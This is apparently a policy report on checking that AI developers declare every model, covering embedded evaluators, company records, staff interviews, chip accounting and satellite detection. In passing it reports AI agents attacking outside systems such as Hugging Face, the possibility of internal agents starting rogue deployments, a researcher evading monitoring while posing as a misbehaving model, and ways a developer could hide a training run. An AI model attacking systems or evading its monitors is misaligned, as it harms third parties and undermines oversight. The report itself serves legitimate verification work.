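A list of models is hard to check against a company's internal records if the two use different names. METR said that Anthropic had shared codenames with it, and that it understood the models had different names inside the company. If an evaluator found a model called "Heron" in a log, she couldn't tell whether it was Model 3 on the list or a model nobody had mentioned, unless the company also gave her a key to the names. She would then need to check that key against records that carry the original names.

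Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's data requests, and the agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR relied on two Anthropic researchers for much of the data and analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. That seems reasonable for a study of research speed, but it means that METR's knowledge of these models came from Anthropic's records and staff.

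The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. For a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with the fuller document could thus dispute the company's reading of its own evidence, but that does not establish whether the document covered every model.

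### Evaluators who work inside the company

Someone who works in an AI developer's office for months may hear about a model that a visitor with a fixed list of requests would have no reason to ask about. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access".

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to that description. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*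 describes agreements that the company signed with four organisations in November.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope, and Anthropic must approve publication |
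| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Agreed claims, selected models and periods, approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with approved models, documents and researchers |
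| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with others.

The reported terms at both companies mention no right to a full inventory of models. At Anthropic, METR might get one by asking. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on the excluded subjects. A list of models and training runs doesn't obviously fall under those exclusions. It might touch on architecture, but it could give the names, dates and compute of past runs without doing so. An employee who knew of an unlisted model would be free to tell METR about it.

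OpenAI's terms make such a discovery less likely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company will provide code, datasets, training run results and query access to intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, specific models and set periods. It may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering.

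Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of one set of internal tests, so the Transluce team would have little reason to ask about other models. METR's first task is broader but has the same difficulty as its earlier work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the task in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* as an assessment of misbehaviour in "our largest reinforcement learning run to date". METR sets its own priorities within that run, but to confirm that no other run is larger, it would need a list of runs or a record of how OpenAI had used its chips.

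In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and chooses which staff they may speak to, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

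Access to Slack messages would help a great deal in checking that the list is complete. At Anthropic, METR learned from informal Slack polls how much faster staff thought they worked with the most capable internal model. People who use a model every day also complain about it in messages and ask each other why it is down. To hide the model from someone reading those messages, the company would have to keep it from most of the staff or get them all to watch what they write.

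### The trade-secret argument

Companies have a serious reason for restricting all this. Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and a declaration of training runs consists largely of such information. After the November report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on both safety and business grounds. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

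The companies also worry that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would be a nuisance for a small field, but the monitoring would do more damage to a search for missing models, because an employee is unlikely to mention one in front of a colleague from the legal department.

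More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for minimum conditions for evaluators, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and let evaluators disclose the limits on their access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) to a system in which everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that companies don't generally make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

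A list of training runs is easier to verify than a judgement about risk. Cotra's complaint applies less to it, since "we made no other run above 10^25 FLOP" is a definite claim that one counterexample would refute. The trade-secret argument is also weaker, because the verifier could read the whole list and publish only whether she found omissions, which would tell a rival little. The public would still have to trust her, and the secrets she read could still leak.

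Relying on invitations can also discourage outsiders from raising concerns. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report, though they stood by their findings. But a verifier who suspects a missing model will often have only weak evidence at first, and she may keep quiet if speaking up could end her access.

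Courts and legislatures can demand information without the company's invitation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what it alleges were 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In such a lawsuit, the state can normally demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. These powers only uncover what someone thinks to ask for, and lawsuits are slow, but lying in response is much riskier than leaving something out of a voluntary briefing.

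### Searching records that the company made for other purposes

Training a large model leaves traces in company systems that have nothing to do with declarations. The verifier can start from those traces and look for matching entries on the company's list. Starting from the list and looking for supporting records would only show that the declared runs took place.

The reinforcement learning for the research model in the earlier example took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. On H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, that is about 42 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips working for 87 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $83 million. The company could easily leave a run this large off a list, but it would have more trouble removing it from the records below.

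| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Who ran a job, when, and on how many chips | What the job computed, and chips outside the scheduler | The developer |
| Storage listings | Files the size of model weights, series of checkpoints, deletions | Disconnected drives, and files in disguise | The developer, or a cloud company if it rents the storage |
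| Access permissions | Which staff can use or copy a model | A model behind a shared or private account | The developer's security team |
| Code repositories | Training settings, and model names in test scripts | Code that staff keep elsewhere | The developer, sometimes with an outside host |
| Cloud bills | How many chip-hours the developer rented | What the chips did, and any chips the developer owns | The cloud company, with a copy at the developer |

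A job scheduler is the program that decides which chips work on which task. Its log is probably the best place to begin, because a large company can't easily share tens of thousands of chips among its teams without one. A search could go like this:

1. The verifier names a period and requires the developer to preserve all records from it, before saying which ones she wants.
2. She watches an administrator export the full log. A summary that someone prepared for her would be much less useful.
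3. She adds up the chip-hours by project and user, since one training run may appear as dozens of jobs after crashes and restarts.
4. She matches every large total to an entry on the declaration, and picks some of the small ones at random.
5. For each total without an entry, she looks up the same dates in the storage listings, code and bills.
6. She asks the people who submitted the jobs what they were doing, and compares their answers with the files.

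The developer might split the hidden run into smaller jobs. To keep every job under 100,000 chip-hours, it would need about 420 of them, spread over different projects so that each project's total looks ordinary. Each job would have to load the checkpoint the previous job saved. The scheduler log might then look harmless while the storage log shows a chain of very large files passing from one small project to the next.

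Job labels are weak evidence, because a job called "customer-inference" may be training a model, and the scheduler log would show the same chips and hours either way. The verifier can learn from the log that something used 42 million chip-hours, but she needs other evidence to establish what it was. Code is useful because a training job needs settings for how to change the weights, while a job that answers customers does not. Test scripts are also useful. A company that has spent $83 million on a model will want to know how good it is, so the model's name may appear in tables of benchmark scores beside the names of declared models.

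Access permissions reveal a model at a different stage, when people start to use it. A company guards its weights by controlling who can query or copy them, and each new model needs a new set of permissions. A verifier could ask to see every change in staff access to models as it happens, including when a new group gains access or when access is widened or suddenly withdrawn. If 300 employees gain access to something that isn't on the list, she can ask about it the next day. These records would reveal little about how the model works, which makes sharing them easier to reconcile with trade secrecy. METR has already used information of this kind, since Anthropic's data included the date a model became available to most employees. A model that stays with a team of five would be much harder to detect this way.

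The company being examined holds nearly all these records. An administrator can delete log entries, rename a file or rewrite the history of a code repository, though copies outside the administrator's reach make this harder. The verifier should get bills directly from the cloud company, much as a financial auditor writes to the bank instead of relying on the client's copy of a statement. Employees may also have older copies of the code on their own machines. But there may be few outside copies to compare if the developer owns its data centres and runs its own storage.

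Outsiders can sometimes tell from the structure of the data that a company's records are incomplete. The Hugging Face investigation began as a two-day visit to OpenAI and grew to six days over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything, but it shows that even a cooperative company may hand over incomplete records at first. Job numbers that jump from 7,000 to 9,000 would also suggest that records are missing.

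The volume of material is also a problem. The same researchers had so much that they left a great deal of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Software should do better at matching job totals to a list, which is simpler than working out why agents attacked a company, but a verifier would still want people to check the unmatched jobs.

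Someone other than the management could also have tampered with the logs. METR concluded that in early 2026 internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR adds that the software would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so doing the same would be very hard for a current model. A company might therefore honestly submit an incomplete list because it does not know everything running on its own machines.

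### Asking the staff

Staff are needed to explain a company's records, and they may also know things that were never recorded. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent approaches to verifying international agreements. Three use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through means such as interviews and whistleblower programmes. The independence is useful because a developer that can fake its logs may still be unable to keep its engineers from talking.

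An interview is more likely to turn up a missing model if the verifier chooses whom to interview. She could draw names at random from the payroll and add people whose jobs would involve them in any large run, such as those who manage the scheduler, buy storage, repair chips or test new models. She would speak to each person alone and ask narrow questions. "Which models did you use last month?" is harder to evade than "Has the company declared everything?", because most engineers have never seen the declaration and can't know what is missing from it. If two people on the same team name different models, she can look into why.

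The published arrangement at OpenAI works differently. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Assessors may ask to speak to further employees, but an unlisted employee couldn't discuss an undeclared model with them without the company knowing. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. That right has some value because repeated refusals on one subject would be a hint.

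A whistleblower comes forward without being asked, and the law protects her in some cases. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

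These protections are poorly suited to reports about undeclared models. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the engineer who ran the training job. They do not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53 also requires no inventory, so leaving a harmless-looking model off a voluntary list would not in itself break the Act. Other employment law may help in some of these cases. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though it is less clear how it would help an engineer in San Francisco. A duty to declare every large run would strengthen whistleblowers' position wherever it applied, because they could report an omission as a violation.

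The chance that someone reports a hidden model also depends on how many people know about it. Suppose that each of *n* people who know has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is 18 per cent for ten people, 64 per cent for fifty and 98 per cent for two hundred. The 2 per cent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the figure is 0.1 per cent, the chance for two hundred people falls to 18 per cent.

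The chances are not independent either. A company would choose the people for a secret project, and it would probably choose loyal ones with a lot of company stock. It could tell most of them that the run was declared, or divide the work so that few saw the whole. But one colleague who speaks up may encourage others. The calculation is best read as a reason to expect more from staff when a model is widely used, because it is hard to keep hundreds of employees quiet about a model they work with every day. If one engineer fine-tunes a version over a weekend, she may be the only person who knows about it.

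### Models that came to light late

Outsiders have already learned about unreleased models after the fact, mostly from the companies. The public heard about Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 on 5 November 2026, up to four months after their training finished. No law required Anthropic to announce them, so this was an ordinary gap in public knowledge rather than a false declaration. But it suggests how far behind an outsider can be if she relies on product launches.

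A model can also become known by causing harm. An unnamed internal research model at Anthropic attacked outside systems during a badly configured security test, as did two models with public names, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched for such cases and notified everyone affected. An internal model had therefore reached outside systems before their owners heard of it from Anthropic. The search also shows that a developer can check hundreds of millions of records of what its models did. A verifier could use the same records to list every model that appears in them, provided she had some assurance that the 481 million transcripts were the complete set.

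In one case, outsiders identified a company's unreleased models themselves, using Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Companies could enter unreleased models under codenames and decide later which scores to make public. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected contests from the site and repeatedly asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They used the answers to identify 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

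The method is cheap and needs no cooperation from the developer, but models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong, partly because their training data includes text generated by other models. The method also works only for models that a company has connected to a public site. Some or all of the 27 variants may have been lightly fine-tuned versions of one model, which a declaration might not have to list.

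## Counting the chips and looking for undeclared computing capacity

A job-scheduler log covers only the chips connected to the scheduler. A developer with another 20,000 H100s elsewhere could use them to train the research model from the earlier example in 87 days, and every job in the log would still match the declaration. To rule this out, the verifier needs a count of all the chips the developer can use, including those it rents or borrows.

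Since some chips are much faster than others, researchers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many operations a second. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI hardware, and its report *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 50,000 chips, mostly Nvidia's newer B200s, as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. A verifier who knew the number of chips but not their type could therefore be wrong about computing capacity by more than a factor of two.

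### One company under a cooperative government

A regulator with government support can count most of a developer's chips using its suppliers' records. Nvidia and AMD know whom they sold chips to, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro know who bought the finished machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for collecting such sales records for the previous few years. Customs records show imports, and the developer's accounts should show what it paid. Even a company that designs its own chips needs outside suppliers. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

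Suppliers' staff can be dishonest too. American prosecutors have accused several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. The verifier should therefore compare the records of the chipmaker, the server maker and the customs service instead of relying on any one of them.

Totals can also mislead, because 5,000 missing chips and 5,000 chips counted twice cancel out. Checking serial numbers avoids this. The verifier takes the manufacturer's list of the chips it sold to the developer, picks some at random and asks to see each one. If 2 per cent are missing, checking 150 gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, however large the fleet is. If only 0.2 per cent are missing, she needs to check about 1,500. She has to choose from the manufacturer's list, because picking chips from the developer's racks would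 only show whether those chips are on the list. The developer would also have to keep its broken chips or prove that it destroyed them. Otherwise, it could claim that any missing chip had been scrapped.

Nvidia did this kind of check on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a gap of 37 per cent. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China. A gap like this gives an inspector reason to ask for an explanation, but it does not show where the chips are.

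A registry of AI chips would help an inspector look for undeclared ones. Each chip would have an entry with its serial number, owner and location, and the owner would have to report every sale, loan or move. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. The registry should cover all owners, because a developer could get undeclared chips through another company. If that company passed chips on without reporting it, the registry would still list them at its location, and an inspector who checked there would find them missing.

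*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes two main ways to keep records of chip locations accurate. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave, which needs no new technology. Or the chips could report their own location. A server at a known place sends a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a five-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before this method is used.

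For rented chips, the cloud company has the best records. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, which they can use to work out how much computing a customer used, and probably whether it was training a large model, without seeing its code. However, each provider knows only its own accounts, so a developer could hide its total use by splitting it among providers, much as bank customers split payments to stay below a reporting limit. The verifier would have to collect records from all the large providers and group the accounts by the company that ultimately controls them.

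This works less well for Google or Meta, which run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies that supply their own computing, but the company under examination would then be confirming its own figures. The verifier would have to rely instead on chip sales and inspections.

Some companies own their chips and lease space for them in someone else's building. Shah and Feldman (2026) describe American and Chinese companies leasing space in the same building. The landlord can tell the verifier how much space and power each tenant has contracted for, but may not know which chips are in the racks.

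Borrowed chips may leave no invoice, for instance if an investor lets the developer use its cluster for free. Outsiders also find it easier to establish who owns chips than who uses them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google as the owner of the chips at a data centre in Nebraska, but lists its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, only as a "speculative" user. A regulator could require the owners of large clusters to declare who used them. The lender and the borrower would then both have to make false declarations to hide a loan.

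### What an error of 2 per cent leaves uncounted

If production and sales records for a developer's fleet are accurate to within 2 per cent, up to 2,000 chips could be unrecorded in a fleet of 100,000, and up to 20,000 in a fleet of 1 million.

If these are H100s running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, the 2,000 chips would take about 145 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 20,000 would take about two weeks, and are also enough to train the research model. The records would have to be accurate to 0.2 per cent to limit the uncounted chips in the larger fleet to 2,000. Fleets as large as this already exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, alone has the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s.

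A regulator with serial numbers may do better than 2 per cent, because it can ask about particular chips. Public estimates are probably worse. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping mistake that had inflated its estimate of the world's AI computing capacity by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the category "Other", where an analyst would look for chips with no known owner.

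### A company helped by its own state

A state that wants its leading developer to have undeclared chips can falsify customs data, tell local cloud companies what to say and keep inspectors out. The verifier, who will probably work for another state or an international body, then has to rely more on evidence from outside the country.

| Evidence | If the government helps the verifier | If the state helps the company |
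|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' sales records | Strong | Useful for foreign chips, weak for chips made at home |
| Customs records | Strong | The exporting countries' records survive |
| Cloud companies' records | Strong, unless the developer is its own provider | Only foreign providers' records survive |
| Leases, permits and power bills | Useful | Unreliable |
| Inspections | The government can compel them | Only if a treaty provides for them and the state complies |
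| Satellite images | Useful for large sites | Survive |
| Foreign intelligence | Seldom needed | Survives, but is hard for others to check |

A state that agrees to inspections may still have good reasons to limit them. War on the Rocks considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, and argues that each additional check may expose strategically valuable information, but that limiting this exposure leaves uncertainty. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can enter more easily later.

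American export controls on chips partly test what a verifier could learn without the other state's help. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total, 3 per cent of the world's, and comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

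Epoch AI estimated the amount of AI computing capacity smuggled into China in two ways. The first added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the estimated number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, giving about 700,000. It is encouraging that the two estimates roughly agree, although some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both.

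The biggest uncertainty in the first calculation is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 per cent, and acknowledges that the available evidence is not enough to determine the figure. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a similarly wide range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

Trade statistics can point to missing chips without identifying any particular shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, and Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Tracing individual shipments gives more specific evidence about far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a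 research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total.

These methods may work less well against a state that is hiding chips from a treaty partner. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so sellers could look for customers openly enough for journalists to find them. Chinese customs statistics also included the servers from Malaysia. A state that had promised to declare all its chips would have a reason to prevent such open selling and to keep such imports out of its statistics.

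### What can be seen from outside

Analysts can use satellite images without the host country's permission, and large AI data centres are easy to spot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the features analysts look for, including big flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is the most useful for estimating a data centre's size. Analysts count the units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and infer how much power the site uses.

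This method put the capacity of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis at 200 to 500 megawatts (MW), compared with a published figure of 300 MW. TechSpot reports that such estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that combining images with permits and hardware specifications gives "surprisingly narrow margins", but the range for Colossus seems too wide to fit that description.

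Converting power into computing capacity adds another source of error. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. Each megawatt would support 2.7 times as much computing in 2028, because newer chips do more with the same power. A verifier who sees the cooling equipment but doesn't know the age of the chips could misjudge the site's computing capacity by that factor, even if her power estimate is exact.

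Images are better for checking claims about a site that analysts already know. Khazna, a data-centre company in the UAE, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for 15. It began removing the extra turbines after complaints.

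Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is harder, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to it. Epoch AI has catalogued 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, but it finds sites through news reports and earlier research as well as satellite images. The catalogue is therefore weak evidence about how many secret sites an analyst would find.

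Koopmanschap and Barten try to establish the smallest facility that outsiders can still recognise. Their answer depends mainly on cooling.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
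| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

They conclude that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this figure is based largely on one analysis. A program written by the researcher Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than the program did.

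Data centres can also be hard to distinguish in electricity records. They draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. MIRI's draft treaty suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. To find sites as small as 0.1 MW, a verifier would have to search among millions of ordinary commercial customers, and she would need the electricity companies' cooperation to begin.

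### Hidden sites and training spread over many places

Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders cannot rule out that a state is hiding a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a state could probably hide 5,000 AI chips at a site. Such a site would draw about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and there were already about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. They assume a well-resourced state that already has the chips, so their conclusion doesn't apply to a company acting alone under a government that wants to catch it.

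These sizes are close to what the verifier is looking for. A single hidden site of 5,000 chips could, over several months, do work on the scale that Baker and colleagues want to account for. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. An agreement with such a threshold would have to rely on declarations and sales records for nearly all clusters below 10,000 chips.

A developer can also train one model across several sites. In a common method, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange their weight changes to keep the copies synchronized. Exchanging them less often requires less network capacity. Google trained its first Gemini model across more than one data centre, so the basic method already works at scale, although Google had very fast connections.

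Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. They think a state determined to break an agreement could afford this even if it made the run 30 per cent more expensive. A verifier looking only for buildings with 100,000 chips would miss the run. Harack and colleagues assume that spreading out training will reduce efficiency very little, and conclude that verification must cover small data centres as well as large ones. They make this pessimistic assumption because they want their proposals to work even if the technology develops in ways that make verification harder.

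More sites also give the verifier more chances to find one. If she had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of the 20 sites, her chance of finding at least one would be 88 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance for each site, it would be 64 per cent. In practice the chances may not be independent, because the same state chooses all the locations and a method that fails at one may fail at the rest. But one undeclared site full of AI chips would be enough to justify a much more intrusive search.

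Intelligence agencies might find that first site through an informant or intercepted messages even if its building looks ordinary. Harack and colleagues expect such work to make it harder for states to get away with incomplete declarations. The size of this effect is difficult to judge from public information. An agency may also be unwilling to show other countries its evidence.

A verifier would also have to look for chips that developers rent abroad. American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in foreign data centres, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures leave those chips out. The chips don't cross the border, so the rentals don't appear in customs records, and a satellite image of the data centre doesn't identify its customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a system for identifying customers to know how China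 uses computing capacity. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight by cloud companies must be international, because developers could otherwise move their work to countries with weaker rules. A verifier would need records from every country with a lot of capacity to rent, including some that have not joined the agreement.

### Starting from the factories

Because buildings are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. They estimate that fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, and some steps are even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a chip to its memory, three companies make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips at these points and follow each one to a monitored data centre. A state with its own chip factories would have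 to let inspectors into those as well.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this worked, the search for hidden sites would only have to cover chips made before the agreement. Many such chips already exist. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is fifty times the 20,000 chips needed for the research model and about as large as Epoch AI's bookkeeping mistake.

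The old chips would gradually become a smaller part of the total. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's stock grew at that rate, today's chips would provide only about 16 per cent of its computing power in two years. But developers also learn to train models with less computation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If that continued, 20,000 chips missing from the first count could train a much more capable model two years later.

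## Recording what the chips did

Even a verifier who has counted every chip relies mainly on job-scheduler logs and other records that the developer controls to learn what the chips did. Researchers have proposed three kinds of instrument that would give her a record the developer can't edit.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses | Does it fit existing chips? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
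| Logging software on the chip | Which weights the chip held, or which jobs it ran | Chips without the software | Only chips with the right security features | Some of the security features are on sale, but complete logging is a proposal |
| Taps on network cables | Samples or hashes of the data sent between machines | Work that stays inside a server or group of servers | Yes, except for taps between individual chips | Ordinary taps are common, but taps for this purpose are at the research stage |
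| Power meters and other sensors | When chips were busy, and how busy | Which model they were working on | Yes | Meters are common, but the methods for interpreting them are unfinished |

### Signed records of every job

A chip starts up by loading system software, which then controls what other programs can do. A feature called secure boot makes the chip check the digital signature on this software and refuse to load any version that an approved party hasn't signed. The approved party is usually the chipmaker, though Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer this role to the verifier. If the approved software keeps a log, the developer can't replace it with software that keeps none without defeating the chip's security. To sign attestations, the chip also needs a secret key that its owner can't read.

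Confidential computing is a related feature that has let auditors test hidden models inside sealed compartments, but it attests only to the jobs the developer chooses to run there. To check that a list is complete, the verifier also needs a record of every other job.

Baker and colleagues outline how secure boot could produce such records:

1. When the developer loads a job, it states whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
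2. The system software examines the code and the data moving through the chips to see whether the statement is true.
3. The software signs a certificate that describes the job.
4. A counter on the chip, which can only go up, keeps the number of certificates issued so far.
5. The verifier collects the certificates and asks the chip for a signed reading of the counter. She puts a fresh random number in her request so that the developer can't send her an old reading.

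If the counter reads 412 and the developer hands over 411 certificates, the certificate for one job is missing. Without the counter, the developer could delete the certificate for the research model without being detected.

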